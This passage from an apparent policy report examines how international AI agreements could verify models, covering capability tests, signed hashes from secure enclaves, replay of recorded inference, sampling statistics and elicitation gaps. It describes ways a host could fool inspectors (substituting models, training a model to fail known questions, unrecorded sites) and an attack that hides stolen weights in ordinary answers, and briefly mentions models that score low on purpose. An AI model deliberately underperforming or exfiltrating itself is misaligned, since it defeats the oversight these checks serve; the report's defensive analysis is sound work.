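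Permitted models used together are the hardest case. One model might be good at finding flaws in software and another at writing code to exploit them, though neither could break into a network alone. Inspectors would have to test the two together, along with the software that connects them. A host state could combine its permitted models in far more ways than inspectors could try.

### What existing proposals do with tests

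AI companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks require stronger security and deployment controls once a model reaches a set level of capability. Governments have instead used training computation as a proxy for capability. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order that is no longer in force set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

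Proposals for international agreements have mostly followed governments in defining thresholds by computation. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Four set thresholds, all in terms of computation, while the other four focus on verification methods and leave the threshold open. The limits on total training computation range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. MIRI's researchers chose the strictest limit for their draft agreement because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

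Scher and Thiergart call evaluations "a more direct measure of AI capabilities progress than compute thresholds". If two countries have agreed to slow down, each could test the other's models to see whether progress is slow. This works only if inspectors have the right model, the weights and the test questions stay secret, and the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Scher and Thiergart think the first two problems are nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, although existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. The third needs substantial scientific progress. Their report lists evaluations as one of three goals for verification, alongside locating AI chips and checking that known chips are not carrying out large training runs.

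The most specific role for tests is in Article XIII of MIRI's draft agreement. The draft would set up a Coalition Technical Body, which could require tests of any model a developer created through declared training within the limits. The body's own officials would run the tests at its facilities or at monitored clusters. Governments could receive a summary of the results, but would not get access to another party's model unless the owner agreed.

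These tests are meant to show whether the limits on computation, chips and research need revising. The technical body would learn how much capability a given amount of computation now produces, and whether a new way of prompting has made an old model much more capable. If the tests showed that developers could now achieve with 10²³ operations what used to take 10²⁴, the body could lower the limit on training, unless the agreement's Executive Council vetoed the change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly proposes that regulators adjust the computation threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best.

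Article XIII therefore uses capability tests to support a limit on computation, whereas the four-premise argument would use them to catch individual models. Article XIII also covers only models from declared training, so it would not cover a stolen model that the host did not train further, or a model that a developer distilled in secret.

### Why a flag is not yet a violation

Nuclear inspectors have experience with measurements that are correct but hard to interpret. Between March and June 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sampled a pilot enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran, for traces of nuclear material. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) reports that the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which was not on Iran's list of declared material.

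Iran replied that it had not enriched any uranium and had brought no nuclear material into the plant before the agency took its first samples. In August it said that the particles must have come from imported centrifuge parts. By then the agency had found two types of highly enriched uranium, as well as differences between samples from different centrifuge casings. It planned to investigate several possible explanations.

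Some of these were much worse for Iran, including undisclosed experiments and the concealment of imported or home-produced material (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*). The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in November 2004 that the evidence tended to support Iran's account. Inspectors also took samples in Pakistan and negotiated over access to old centrifuge parts there. A Western diplomat confirmed in Associated Press' *UN Agency Findings Support Iranian Claims on Uranium* (2005) that tests had traced the particles to imported equipment, with parts from Pakistan. This was more than two years after the agency had told Iran about the particles. Some of the contamination remained unexplained, and IAEA (2006) describes further work on its source.

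Inspectors also found undeclared depleted uranium in a sample of material from an Iranian laboratory during the same period, and this time the explanation was less innocent. Iran had repeatedly denied any experiments to produce such material, but in August 2003 it acknowledged some experiments from around the early 1990s, according to the IAEA. The agency concluded that Iran should have reported them. In both cases, inspectors had found uranium missing from the declaration, but the measurement alone could not show why it was missing.

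A flag on an AI model could also have several explanations. The developer might have updated a licensed model and forgotten to register the new version. The test questions might have leaked into the training data and raised the score. The host state might have stolen the model. Inspectors could rule out some of these quickly, for example by repeating the test with new questions, but finding out which model a distilled model was trained to imitate might take much longer.

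MIRI's draft agreement has a procedure for this sort of dispute. A government that suspects a violation notifies the other government, which has to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If that fails, the Executive Council can examine the evidence and may approve an inspection. If it finds a violation, it can impose consequences, such as extra monitoring or a call for sanctions.

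Five days is short compared with two years, but a host state could copy a model or use it for a cyberattack in that time. An agreement would probably need a rule for what happens to a flagged model during the inquiry. If the host has to switch it off, false alarms will disrupt legitimate use. If the host may keep running it, a state that has broken the agreement benefits from any delay in the inquiry.

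The parties would also have to agree on how many inquiries to allow. Daley cites the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. They disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations.

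### Templates and attributes

Inspectors of nuclear warheads would face a choice similar to the one between identity checks and capability tests. Existing treaties count missiles, submarines and bombers, but a future treaty might limit the warheads themselves. Inspectors would then have to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead without learning its secret design. Yan and Glaser review two ways to do this in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

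Inspectors can also make a template by recording the radiation from a warhead they believe is genuine, then compare other warheads with it. One American system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind trial. The main difficulty is being sure the reference warhead is genuine, so inspectors might choose one at random from missiles already in service. The template also has to be stored securely, because it contains design information.

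In an attribute check, inspectors measure certain properties and compare them with agreed values. A system that Russian scientists built with American support checked three properties: whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than two kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. Inspectors need no reference warhead for this, but they cannot tell which type of warhead they are inspecting. Countries must also agree on the values, and Yan and Glaser found no consensus on the exact thresholds even for basic attributes.

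An identity check on an AI model works like a template, and a capability test works like an attribute check. Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat, and suggest attributes as a complement. For AI, identity checks are also harder to cheat if inspectors use a list of permitted models, since a host cannot practically make a different model produce a hash on the list. A list of forbidden models would be much weaker, because the host could change a few weights to avoid a match.

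Attribute checks are likely to be less reliable for AI models than for warheads, even if the parties agree on a threshold, because cheating may be easier. To pass off a fake warhead as real, a state has to include the right properties, and more than two kilograms of suitable plutonium is expensive. A state hiding a capable AI model has to make an ability seem absent, which may only require the model to give wrong answers.

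### The chance of catching a violation

For a capability test to expose a forbidden model, three things have to happen. The model has to be at a declared site, it has to be the one that inspectors test, and the test has to show its ability. If the second and third probabilities each assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, the overall chance is their product:

P(catch) = P(declared site) × P(right model tested) × P(test shows ability)

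If the three steps had success rates of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6 (invented values), inspectors would catch about half of the violations, since 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 0.51. This is true even though two of the steps would succeed at least 90% of the time.

Improving the weakest step helps most. If better tests raise the chance of showing the ability from 0.6 to 0.8, the overall chance rises from 0.51 to about 0.68. A perfect identity check would raise it only to 0.54. Repeating the test might also help, but less than it would if the results were independent. Two independent tests, each with a 0.6 chance of showing the ability, would have a combined chance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. But if the first test failed because nobody knew the right prompting technique, the second would probably fail for the same reason.

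The host state can also lower the first value by running the forbidden model at an undeclared site. If that value falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the overall chance drops to about 0.11, and even a perfect test of the right model could not raise it above 0.2.

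## Testing the model that is really in use

A host state that wants to hide a capable model can give inspectors a weaker one to test while the capable one runs in the next hall. It can also let them test the real model and then train it further after they leave. In either case, the inspectors won't know what the site is running, even if the test itself is flawless. An identity check has to rule this out by comparing the tested model with the models on the servers.

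### Why a model's name is not enough

Developers sell access to a model under a name that covers more than the weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) also lists the system prompt (hidden instructions to the model), the documents the model can look up, the filters against misuse, the settings, the software and the hardware. A company can change any of these and keep the name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their results still held.

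Ristea and Mavroudis also tested the codes that OpenAI attached to some responses. Each code was supposed to identify the configuration behind the response. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six named models and collected 69,600 codes. The most stable model name, a dated version from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the least stable returned 223. No code accounted for more than 18.8 percent of a model's responses. Many of these differences may be harmless, such as a switch between servers, but OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code depends on. An inspector could not use the code to tie a test result to a particular system.

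Hashes of the weights, kept on an agreed list of permitted models, are much better labels, but the list would also need to cover any adapters, the system prompt and the software that connects the model to its tools. For example, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for checks between rival states, would require developers to get both the model and the surrounding software onto the list before any use, including use inside their own company.

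A host could still run one model and report the hash of another, so inspectors need a way to check that the reported hash belongs to the model that is running.

### Signed hashes from secure enclaves

A secure enclave can provide this link. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works on current chips:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
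2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs a report that contains all the hashes.
3. The inspector supplies a random number that the report has to include. This prevents the host from sending an old report.
4. The inspector compares the hashes with the expected values. To find those values, someone rebuilds the software from its public source code, which should produce an identical file.

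The same method works for weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave hashes the weights, including an adapter, once at startup. Signed statements then link that hash to a particular input and output. If inspectors see the same hash during the test and in statements from ordinary use, they know the weights are the same. Scher and Thiergart suggest using enclaves in this way to compare a model being evaluated with the deployed one.

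Trask and colleagues ran a test in an enclave with a model and prompts that were both secret. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and evaluators from AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, used unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The tests ran on an H100 GPU in Google's cloud, with a reported overhead of less than 5 percent. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

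The pilot left some gaps that would matter more between rival states. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's software for running Gemini, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's report, so the evaluators had to partly trust the company whose model they were testing. The pilot's purpose was to keep secrets, but an arms-control inspector would also have to find the same hash on the servers that handle ordinary traffic.

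A signed hash covers only what the enclave measured. The security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's private AI service, eight of them severe, according to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). One was that the system loaded configuration files after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run other code without changing the hash. A host state might similarly add an adapter to a model after the enclave has hashed the model.

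The arrangement also depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues explain that breaking the guarantees would require the cloud company and the manufacturer to collude, which most customers can reasonably rule out. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier proposal to run safety benchmarks in enclaves, also depends on trust in the vendor. But Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese inspector of an American site would have to trust the rival's industry. An American inspector in China would instead worry that the host could attack the chips, since it has them in its own building and can practise on identical ones.

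*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to govern models at the inference stage. Fifteen already have some commercial technology in use, but the paper finds none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Recording traffic and replaying a sample

Replay does not require the two sides to trust the same chips. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, inspectors install network taps, which copy the traffic entering and leaving the host's AI servers. The taps hash the traffic and send only the signed hashes to the inspectors, while the host keeps the full record. The inspectors can use the hashes to tell if the host later changes the record.

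Inspectors then choose some hashes at random. For each one, the host must bring the recorded prompt and response, and the model that supposedly produced the response, into a sealed room with no connection to the outside. Computers in the room check the record against the hash and run the model again. If the model is on the list and reproduces the response, the room releases a short message in an agreed format, such as a pass.

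The draft assumes that a government cannot trust any chip it did not make, even after inspection. Each side therefore repeats the important calculations on its own hardware, and the two compare results. Guards and cameras watch the site, and sensors check for hidden radio or sound signals. According to the draft, governments and companies would probably accept this only if it cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has yet built the whole system.

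### When the replay does not match exactly

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even with the same settings. Chips round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers slightly changes the result. That order can depend on how many requests a chip is handling at once. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of a single prompt gave 80 different outputs. A dishonest host could blame any mismatch on rounding.

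Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure how large a mismatch rounding can explain. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so an inspector who has the seed can reproduce it. The inspector runs the recorded text through the model and calculates for each position:

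gap = highest total − total for the recorded token

The gap is zero if the inspector's calculation selects the recorded token. Suppose instead that the calculation gives "house" a total of 7.31 and "home" 7.30 (these numbers are invented), and the record contains "home". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. If the record contains "castle", with a total of 4.10, the gap is 3.21, and it becomes more likely that a different model or different settings were used. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest runs.

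Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million tokens for each setup. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. They then tried to detect 4-bit quantization, in which an operator stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. With 300 tokens of output, the method separated the 4-bit version from the original with an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A compressed copy is very similar to the original, so a completely different model should usually be easier to detect.

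The method requires no extra computation from the host, but the inspector's computer needs the weights, the prompt, the seed and honest runs for comparison. The method is less sensitive if honest hosts use different kinds of chips. With a mixture of A100 and H200 chips, the standard version could not reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it could when the inspector's hardware and software matched the host's.

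Karvonen and colleagues also describe a faster version that compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It detects 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But these records show only that the listed model processed the text, not that it generated it. A host could generate text with an unlisted model, run it through the listed one and submit the resulting records. The seed-based version is better here because the listed model would have to choose the same words.

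*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to detect theft of a model's weights. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by choosing slightly unusual words. The proposed system records every answer, replays a random sample on a separate server and flags words that the model was unlikely to produce with the seed used for that answer.

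Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with about 3 to 30 billion weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the system limited hidden information to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. If a 1,000-gigabyte model ran on a server that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, an attacker would need at least 200 days to copy out the weights, instead of one. Slowing theft is useful for an agreement because a stolen copy could run at an undeclared site. However, they assume that the log is complete and nobody can alter it, that the attacker cannot predict the samples, and that the weights cannot leave by another route. A company can arrange much of this against one compromised server, but a host state controls the whole building, so inspectors would need their own taps and guards.

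In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya, who works at MIRI, tries to remove the uncertainty altogether. Cankaya found that rounding is mostly predictable. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software, number format, division of work between chips and number of simultaneous requests. Only the number of requests changes during normal operation, so the host has to record just one extra integer each time the model runs. An earlier approach, which forced the software to give the same result for any number of requests, reduced capacity by about 20 percent.

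The tests covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models. Results were repeatable except for some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Qwen3 8B, for example, gave repeatable results with one piece of software but not with another. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, including a full pass through Qwen3 4B. Inspectors might therefore not need the host's type of chip, though the paper does not show that this would be practical for a frontier model.

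Exact replay would also make it harder for a host to hide undeclared requests among the declared ones, because an extra request often changes the rounding of the others. But for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number of simultaneous requests stopped affecting how the chip processed the prompt, so an extra request would not change those results.

### Checks that keep the weights hidden

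All these replay methods need a computer that holds the host's weights. A cryptographic proof can avoid this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which the developer first publishes a commitment. This is a code that fixes the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and token-selection rule without revealing any of them. The model then runs normally while the software records intermediate results. Afterwards, a separate program proves that a random sample of the calculations agrees with the commitment. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

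A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds to generate on a graphics chip and about 10 milliseconds to check. Song also ran the system on Qwen3-4B and proved one part of the process for Qwen3-30B-A3B in 1.5 seconds, using weights that were already public. He has not yet completed the argument that the fastest version's proofs reveal nothing about the weights.

The default settings would also be too loose for arms control. Song designed them to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and they accept a response even if just under half of its computation or tokens break the rules. A host could therefore let an unlisted model write the most important 40 percent of an answer. Reducing the tolerance from a half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315, which makes each proof about 6.6 times as much work.

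*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take milliseconds instead of minutes, but they only detect a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the expected one. The paper also describes a procedure for settling disputes between two computers that report different results. If at least one of them is honest, the procedure identifies the correct result in a few steps, even for a large model. This could suit two governments that each replay the same record. Jin and colleagues extend their spot checks of fine-tuning to inference, using an enclave that recomputes a few layers of the model at a time.

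If the host provides neither records nor weights, inspectors can only compare answers. One method that Ristea and Mavroudis cite, LLMmap, uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95 percent accuracy. This would expose a careless substitution. But a host that knows or guesses the questions can train the substitute to answer them like the listed model. It can also send the inspectors' questions to the listed model and all other users' questions to the substitute. Comparing answers takes little effort and may be good enough for routine monitoring of public services, but it provides weak evidence when a state is trying to cheat.

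### How many samples are enough

Suppose that a share f of the recorded responses came from an unlisted model, and inspectors replay n responses at random. As with the chip inspections that Shavit proposed, the chance that all n samples miss the unlisted model is (1 − f)ⁿ. Therefore:

P(catch) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share from the unlisted model | 300 samples | 3,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
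| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Inspectors need about 3/f samples for a 95 percent chance. Total traffic makes almost no difference, so a site that handles ten million responses a day needs about as many samples as one that handles ten thousand. At the larger site, 3,000 replays would be 0.03 percent of a day's responses. Replays also take less computing time than the original responses, because the model can process a finished text all at once instead of writing it token by token.

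Random sampling is much more likely to catch regular use of an unlisted model than a single operation. If a hacking team uses an unlisted model for 1,000 of the site's ten million responses in a day, f is 0.01 percent, and inspectors who take 3,000 samples that day have a 26 percent chance of catching it. If the team does this every day, the chance rises to 95 percent after ten days. A cheat could also put the forbidden work into a few very long responses. Inspectors could counter this by giving longer responses a higher chance of selection.

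The formula assumes that a replay always detects the unlisted model. If it does so only half the time, f is effectively halved, and the probability of detecting a 1 percent share with 300 samples falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 3,000 replays would produce about 30 false alarms, but only about three real detections if 0.1 percent of responses came from an unlisted model. Inspectors could repeat the check on more text from the same source, but exact replay would help because rounding could no longer cause false alarms.

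Hardware faults would still cause some mismatches. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory. The checks won't deter a host that can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction. But if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The draft paper recommends extensive testing to learn which faults are common, and agreed steps for investigating the rest.

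The most important assumption is that the records are complete. The share f refers only to recorded responses, so if the unlisted model's work is never recorded, f is zero and no number of samples will reveal the model. This might happen if the host bypasses a tap, or runs the model for its own researchers on machines whose traffic doesn't cross one. Inspectors can look for missing work by comparing the records with the site's capacity. If its chips could have generated 100 billion tokens in a week and the records contain 60 billion, the host should have to explain the difference, which might be due to idle chips. Neither sampling nor this comparison can be used at undeclared sites, which have no taps or records.

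### Protecting secrets during an inspection

The host has to protect its training methods, its software, its users' conversations and, above all, its weights. Inspectors have to protect their test questions, because a host that obtained them could, for example, train the model to fail on exactly those questions. The usual worry in commercial testing is that leaked questions will raise a model's score, but in arms control a host would have more reason to lower it. Some questions, such as those about biological weapons, may also be dangerous to share.

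Before the Gemini pilot, either the developer normally had to risk handing over the model or the evaluator had to risk sending its questions to the developer, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the pilot's software. In the pilot's enclave, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

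Each side's program may also contain secrets, which makes it hard for the other side to approve it. Trask and colleagues describe a design in which each side can black out parts of its code if the software confirms that those parts only use functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This works for asking a model questions and marking the answers, but inspectors may also need to retrain the model or examine its internal calculations, which would require more access.

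A mutually trusted data centre is another way to protect both sides. Scher and Thiergart define it as a facility that all parties are confident will not leak information about the work they rerun there. Inspectors could use it for capability tests as well as replays, with the host's weights and their own questions on the same computers. It would have far more room than a single enclave, and guards could watch it continuously. But someone has to supply the chips, and Scher and Thiergart call the requirement "a tall order". The sealed room in the network-tap design is meant to provide the same benefits without a chip that both sides trust. But the inspectors' computer would temporarily hold the host's weights, so the host would have to make sure the computer never left the room and wipe its memory.

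In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, propose accepting much of the exposure instead. Under their plan, called whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read but not change the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question staff and use AI agents to search the files for possible violations.

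To check a model's identity, such inspectors could look up which weights each server loads and ask the engineers about anything odd. This requires no new technology and could begin much sooner than replay with network taps. But the inspectors would read logs from systems that the host operates, and a government that cooperates with its companies might falsify the logs. Choussat and Khoja rely on the combination of digital records, physical presence and interviews to make falsification difficult.

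Choussat and Khoja argue that states can already steal most of the trade secrets an inspection would reveal. Employees change jobs and publish research, companies share their discoveries widely on internal message systems, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into networks. Inspection would therefore expose less new information than it seems to, which weakens the objection from critics of a slowdown that no country would show its rival so many secrets.

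This reply is more convincing for research ideas than for weights. A rival that learns of a better training method still needs chips and time to use it, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. The access that Choussat and Khoja list does not include copies of the weights, but inspectors with broad physical access would be closer to them than most spies. The country with the better models would also give up more than it received. It might accept this if it feared an uncontrolled race more than losing its lead. That is roughly the situation Choussat and Khoja have in mind.

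A second objection is that rivals could keep their best projects out of the inspected companies. Choussat and Khoja answer that chip production is concentrated enough for auditors to count the chips and compare the total with the declared projects. Whole-lab inspection therefore depends on finding undeclared sites as much as the other methods do.

It would also need many skilled people. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million (Uppsala University, 2026). The companies under inspection might hire away the best inspectors. Automated replay would need fewer inspectors, but people would still have to guard the equipment and investigate mismatches.

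The three arrangements could be combined. Human inspectors could come first, while engineers test network taps and a sealed room at a few sites. Enclaves would be useful where the parties trust the chip maker, such as between allies or between a government and its own companies.

### When a change needs a new test

Developers update their models often. If each new hash required a full capability test, inspectors would fall behind. For example, if a test took two weeks and a developer released a version every week, the tested version would never be current. But if the old result stayed valid after an update, a host could pass the test and then train the model to do what the agreement forbids.

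Ristea and Mavroudis point out that regulators without a reliable identity check must either retest on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every use as potentially involving an untested system. With a reliable check, an old result remains valid as long as the configuration stays the same. Inspectors then have to decide which changes matter. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires developers to disclose any "substantial modification", but an international agreement would need a more precise rule.

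One option is to give every new hash a short test and to require a full test after a certain amount of further training. Suppose the limit is 10²² operations. Further training of the 400-billion-weight model in the earlier examples takes about 2.4 × 10¹² operations per token, so the developer would reach the limit after roughly 4.2 billion tokens. The limit would have to apply to the total training since the last full test, because otherwise a developer could avoid it by making ten updates of a billion tokens each. To enforce this, inspectors would need some training records, but only from the last fully tested version onwards.

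The amount of computation used in further training is only a rough guide to how much a model has changed. A small amount of training on well-chosen examples might add a dangerous skill, and a large amount might improve only the model's French. Choussat and Khoja suggest measuring how much further training improves a model's capabilities and efficiency, and using the result to decide whether the developer may deploy it. The short test could measure this improvement if it covered the capabilities in the agreement. A clear rise in the score would lead to a full test even if the training was brief.

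Ansari notes that a model can become more capable when its operator lets it reason for longer, try a problem many times, or use tools and a permanent memory. None of these changes the weights, so a hash of the weights would stay the same. The list of permitted models should therefore specify the tools and the maximum effort that inspectors used in the test, and a host that wanted to exceed them would have to ask for another test. A compressed 4-bit copy, by contrast, has a new hash and would fail a strict replay, but it is unlikely to be more capable than the original, so a short test should be enough to add it to the list.

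A test result can also become outdated even if nobody has changed the model, because researchers may discover a better way to use it. Uppsala University contrasts the inspection rules for chemical weapons, which have largely held since 1997, with AI capabilities, which change over 6 to 24 months. Letting results expire after perhaps six months would limit this risk, and inspectors could test sooner if someone published an important new technique. While a new version is waiting to be tested, the host could keep using the old one. This would make the delay less of a burden for an honest developer and remove the main reason to run the new model early.

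## Getting a cooperative model to show its full ability

This section assumes that the host state gives inspectors everything they ask for, including the right model, and that the model tries its best on every task. (The next section covers models that score low on purpose.) Its score can still be too low, because the inspectors may not know how to get the best work out of the model.

### What a score measures

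A score measures how a model performs in a particular setup, which includes the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the computation allowed per task and the agent software. Agent software lets a model work in steps by running its commands and feeding the results back to it. Changing any part of this setup can change the score.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that inspectors measure and the best score that a well-resourced user could reach with the same model:

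gap = best reachable score − measured score

If inspectors measure 30 percent on a hacking test and an expert team could reach 50 percent, the gap is 20 percentage points. In practice, nobody knows what an expert team could reach. If a second team tries and gets 45 percent, the inspectors learn that their gap was at least 15 points, but not how much is left. In an agreement between states, the well-resourced user is a government with its own engineers and chips and months to spare, so the gap has to include what that government could gain from some further training as well as from better prompts.

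Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's score. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on three sets of competition mathematics problems. It used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, but no mathematics. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10 percent lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On two of the three tests, a drop of that size would have moved GLM-5.2 from second or third place among five models to last.

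The token budget is a less obvious part of the setup. When a model works as an agent, CAISI counts "weighted tokens". Output tokens count in full, new input tokens count 23 percent, and every input token counts another 2 percent each time the model reads it. An agent rereads much of its history at every step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, takes in 300,000 tokens of new text and reads 20 million tokens in total. It has used 200,000 + 69,000 + 400,000 = 669,000 weighted tokens. That is within the 1 million CAISI allows on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language, but over the 500,000 it allows on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Rereading accounts for about 60 percent of the total, so software that shortened the history would let the same model work for longer on the same budget.

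CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', likely because of the system prompt, agent software and token budget it uses.

### How large the gap can be

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues gave an early estimate of how much a model can be improved after its initial training. They reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, agent software, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and ways of generating data for further training. Because these help on different tasks, they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation would have produced the same improvement. The gain was more than 5 for most and more than 20 for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

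Such gains could undermine a limit on training computation. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a developer that used 9 × 10²³ operations would be within the limit of 10²⁴, but a fivefold gain would make its model perform the task in question as well as one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original computation would take 9 × 10²¹ operations, well below the draft's separate cap on post-training.

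The fivefold figure needs some care because Davidson and colleagues compared published results and ran no experiments of their own. Developers have also since built many of these techniques into their models, which now routinely reason at length and use tools. Today's scores therefore already include part of the gain, and inspectors probably shouldn't add another factor of five.

Newer models have an effort setting. In its documentation for its next model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai lists three levels (low, high and max) and tells anyone who wants to reproduce its test results to keep the default, max. For one test of expert knowledge, the company let the model write up to 163,840 tokens and used a method of managing the model's history. An inspector who chose the low setting to save money, or cut answers off early, would measure a weaker system than the one Z.ai tested.

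The number of attempts matters most when a model succeeds only occasionally. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

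If Kimi K3 succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time, an inspector who tries once has a 90 percent chance of seeing it fail, but a user who tries 30 times has a 96 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9³⁰). Even ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent.

A government can easily afford more attempts. CAISI (2026), in its evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, lists a price of $3.48 per million output tokens, so an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs at most $348, and 30 attempts cost about $10,000. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there may overstate what a model could do to a well-guarded company.

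Further training can produce the largest gains. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Both use the same 700-billion-weight base model, and the company credits all the gains to further post-training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). ExploitBench, a test given to both models, measures how far a model gets from triggering a crash towards taking full control, using 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent. Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

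Those two scores come from different testers, so the comparison is inexact. Figures differ even for GLM-5.2 alone, which UK AISI / CAISI scored at 24 percent on the same test two weeks after CAISI's figure. But a third government body, Japan's AI Safety Institute, found a similar improvement. It reported in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

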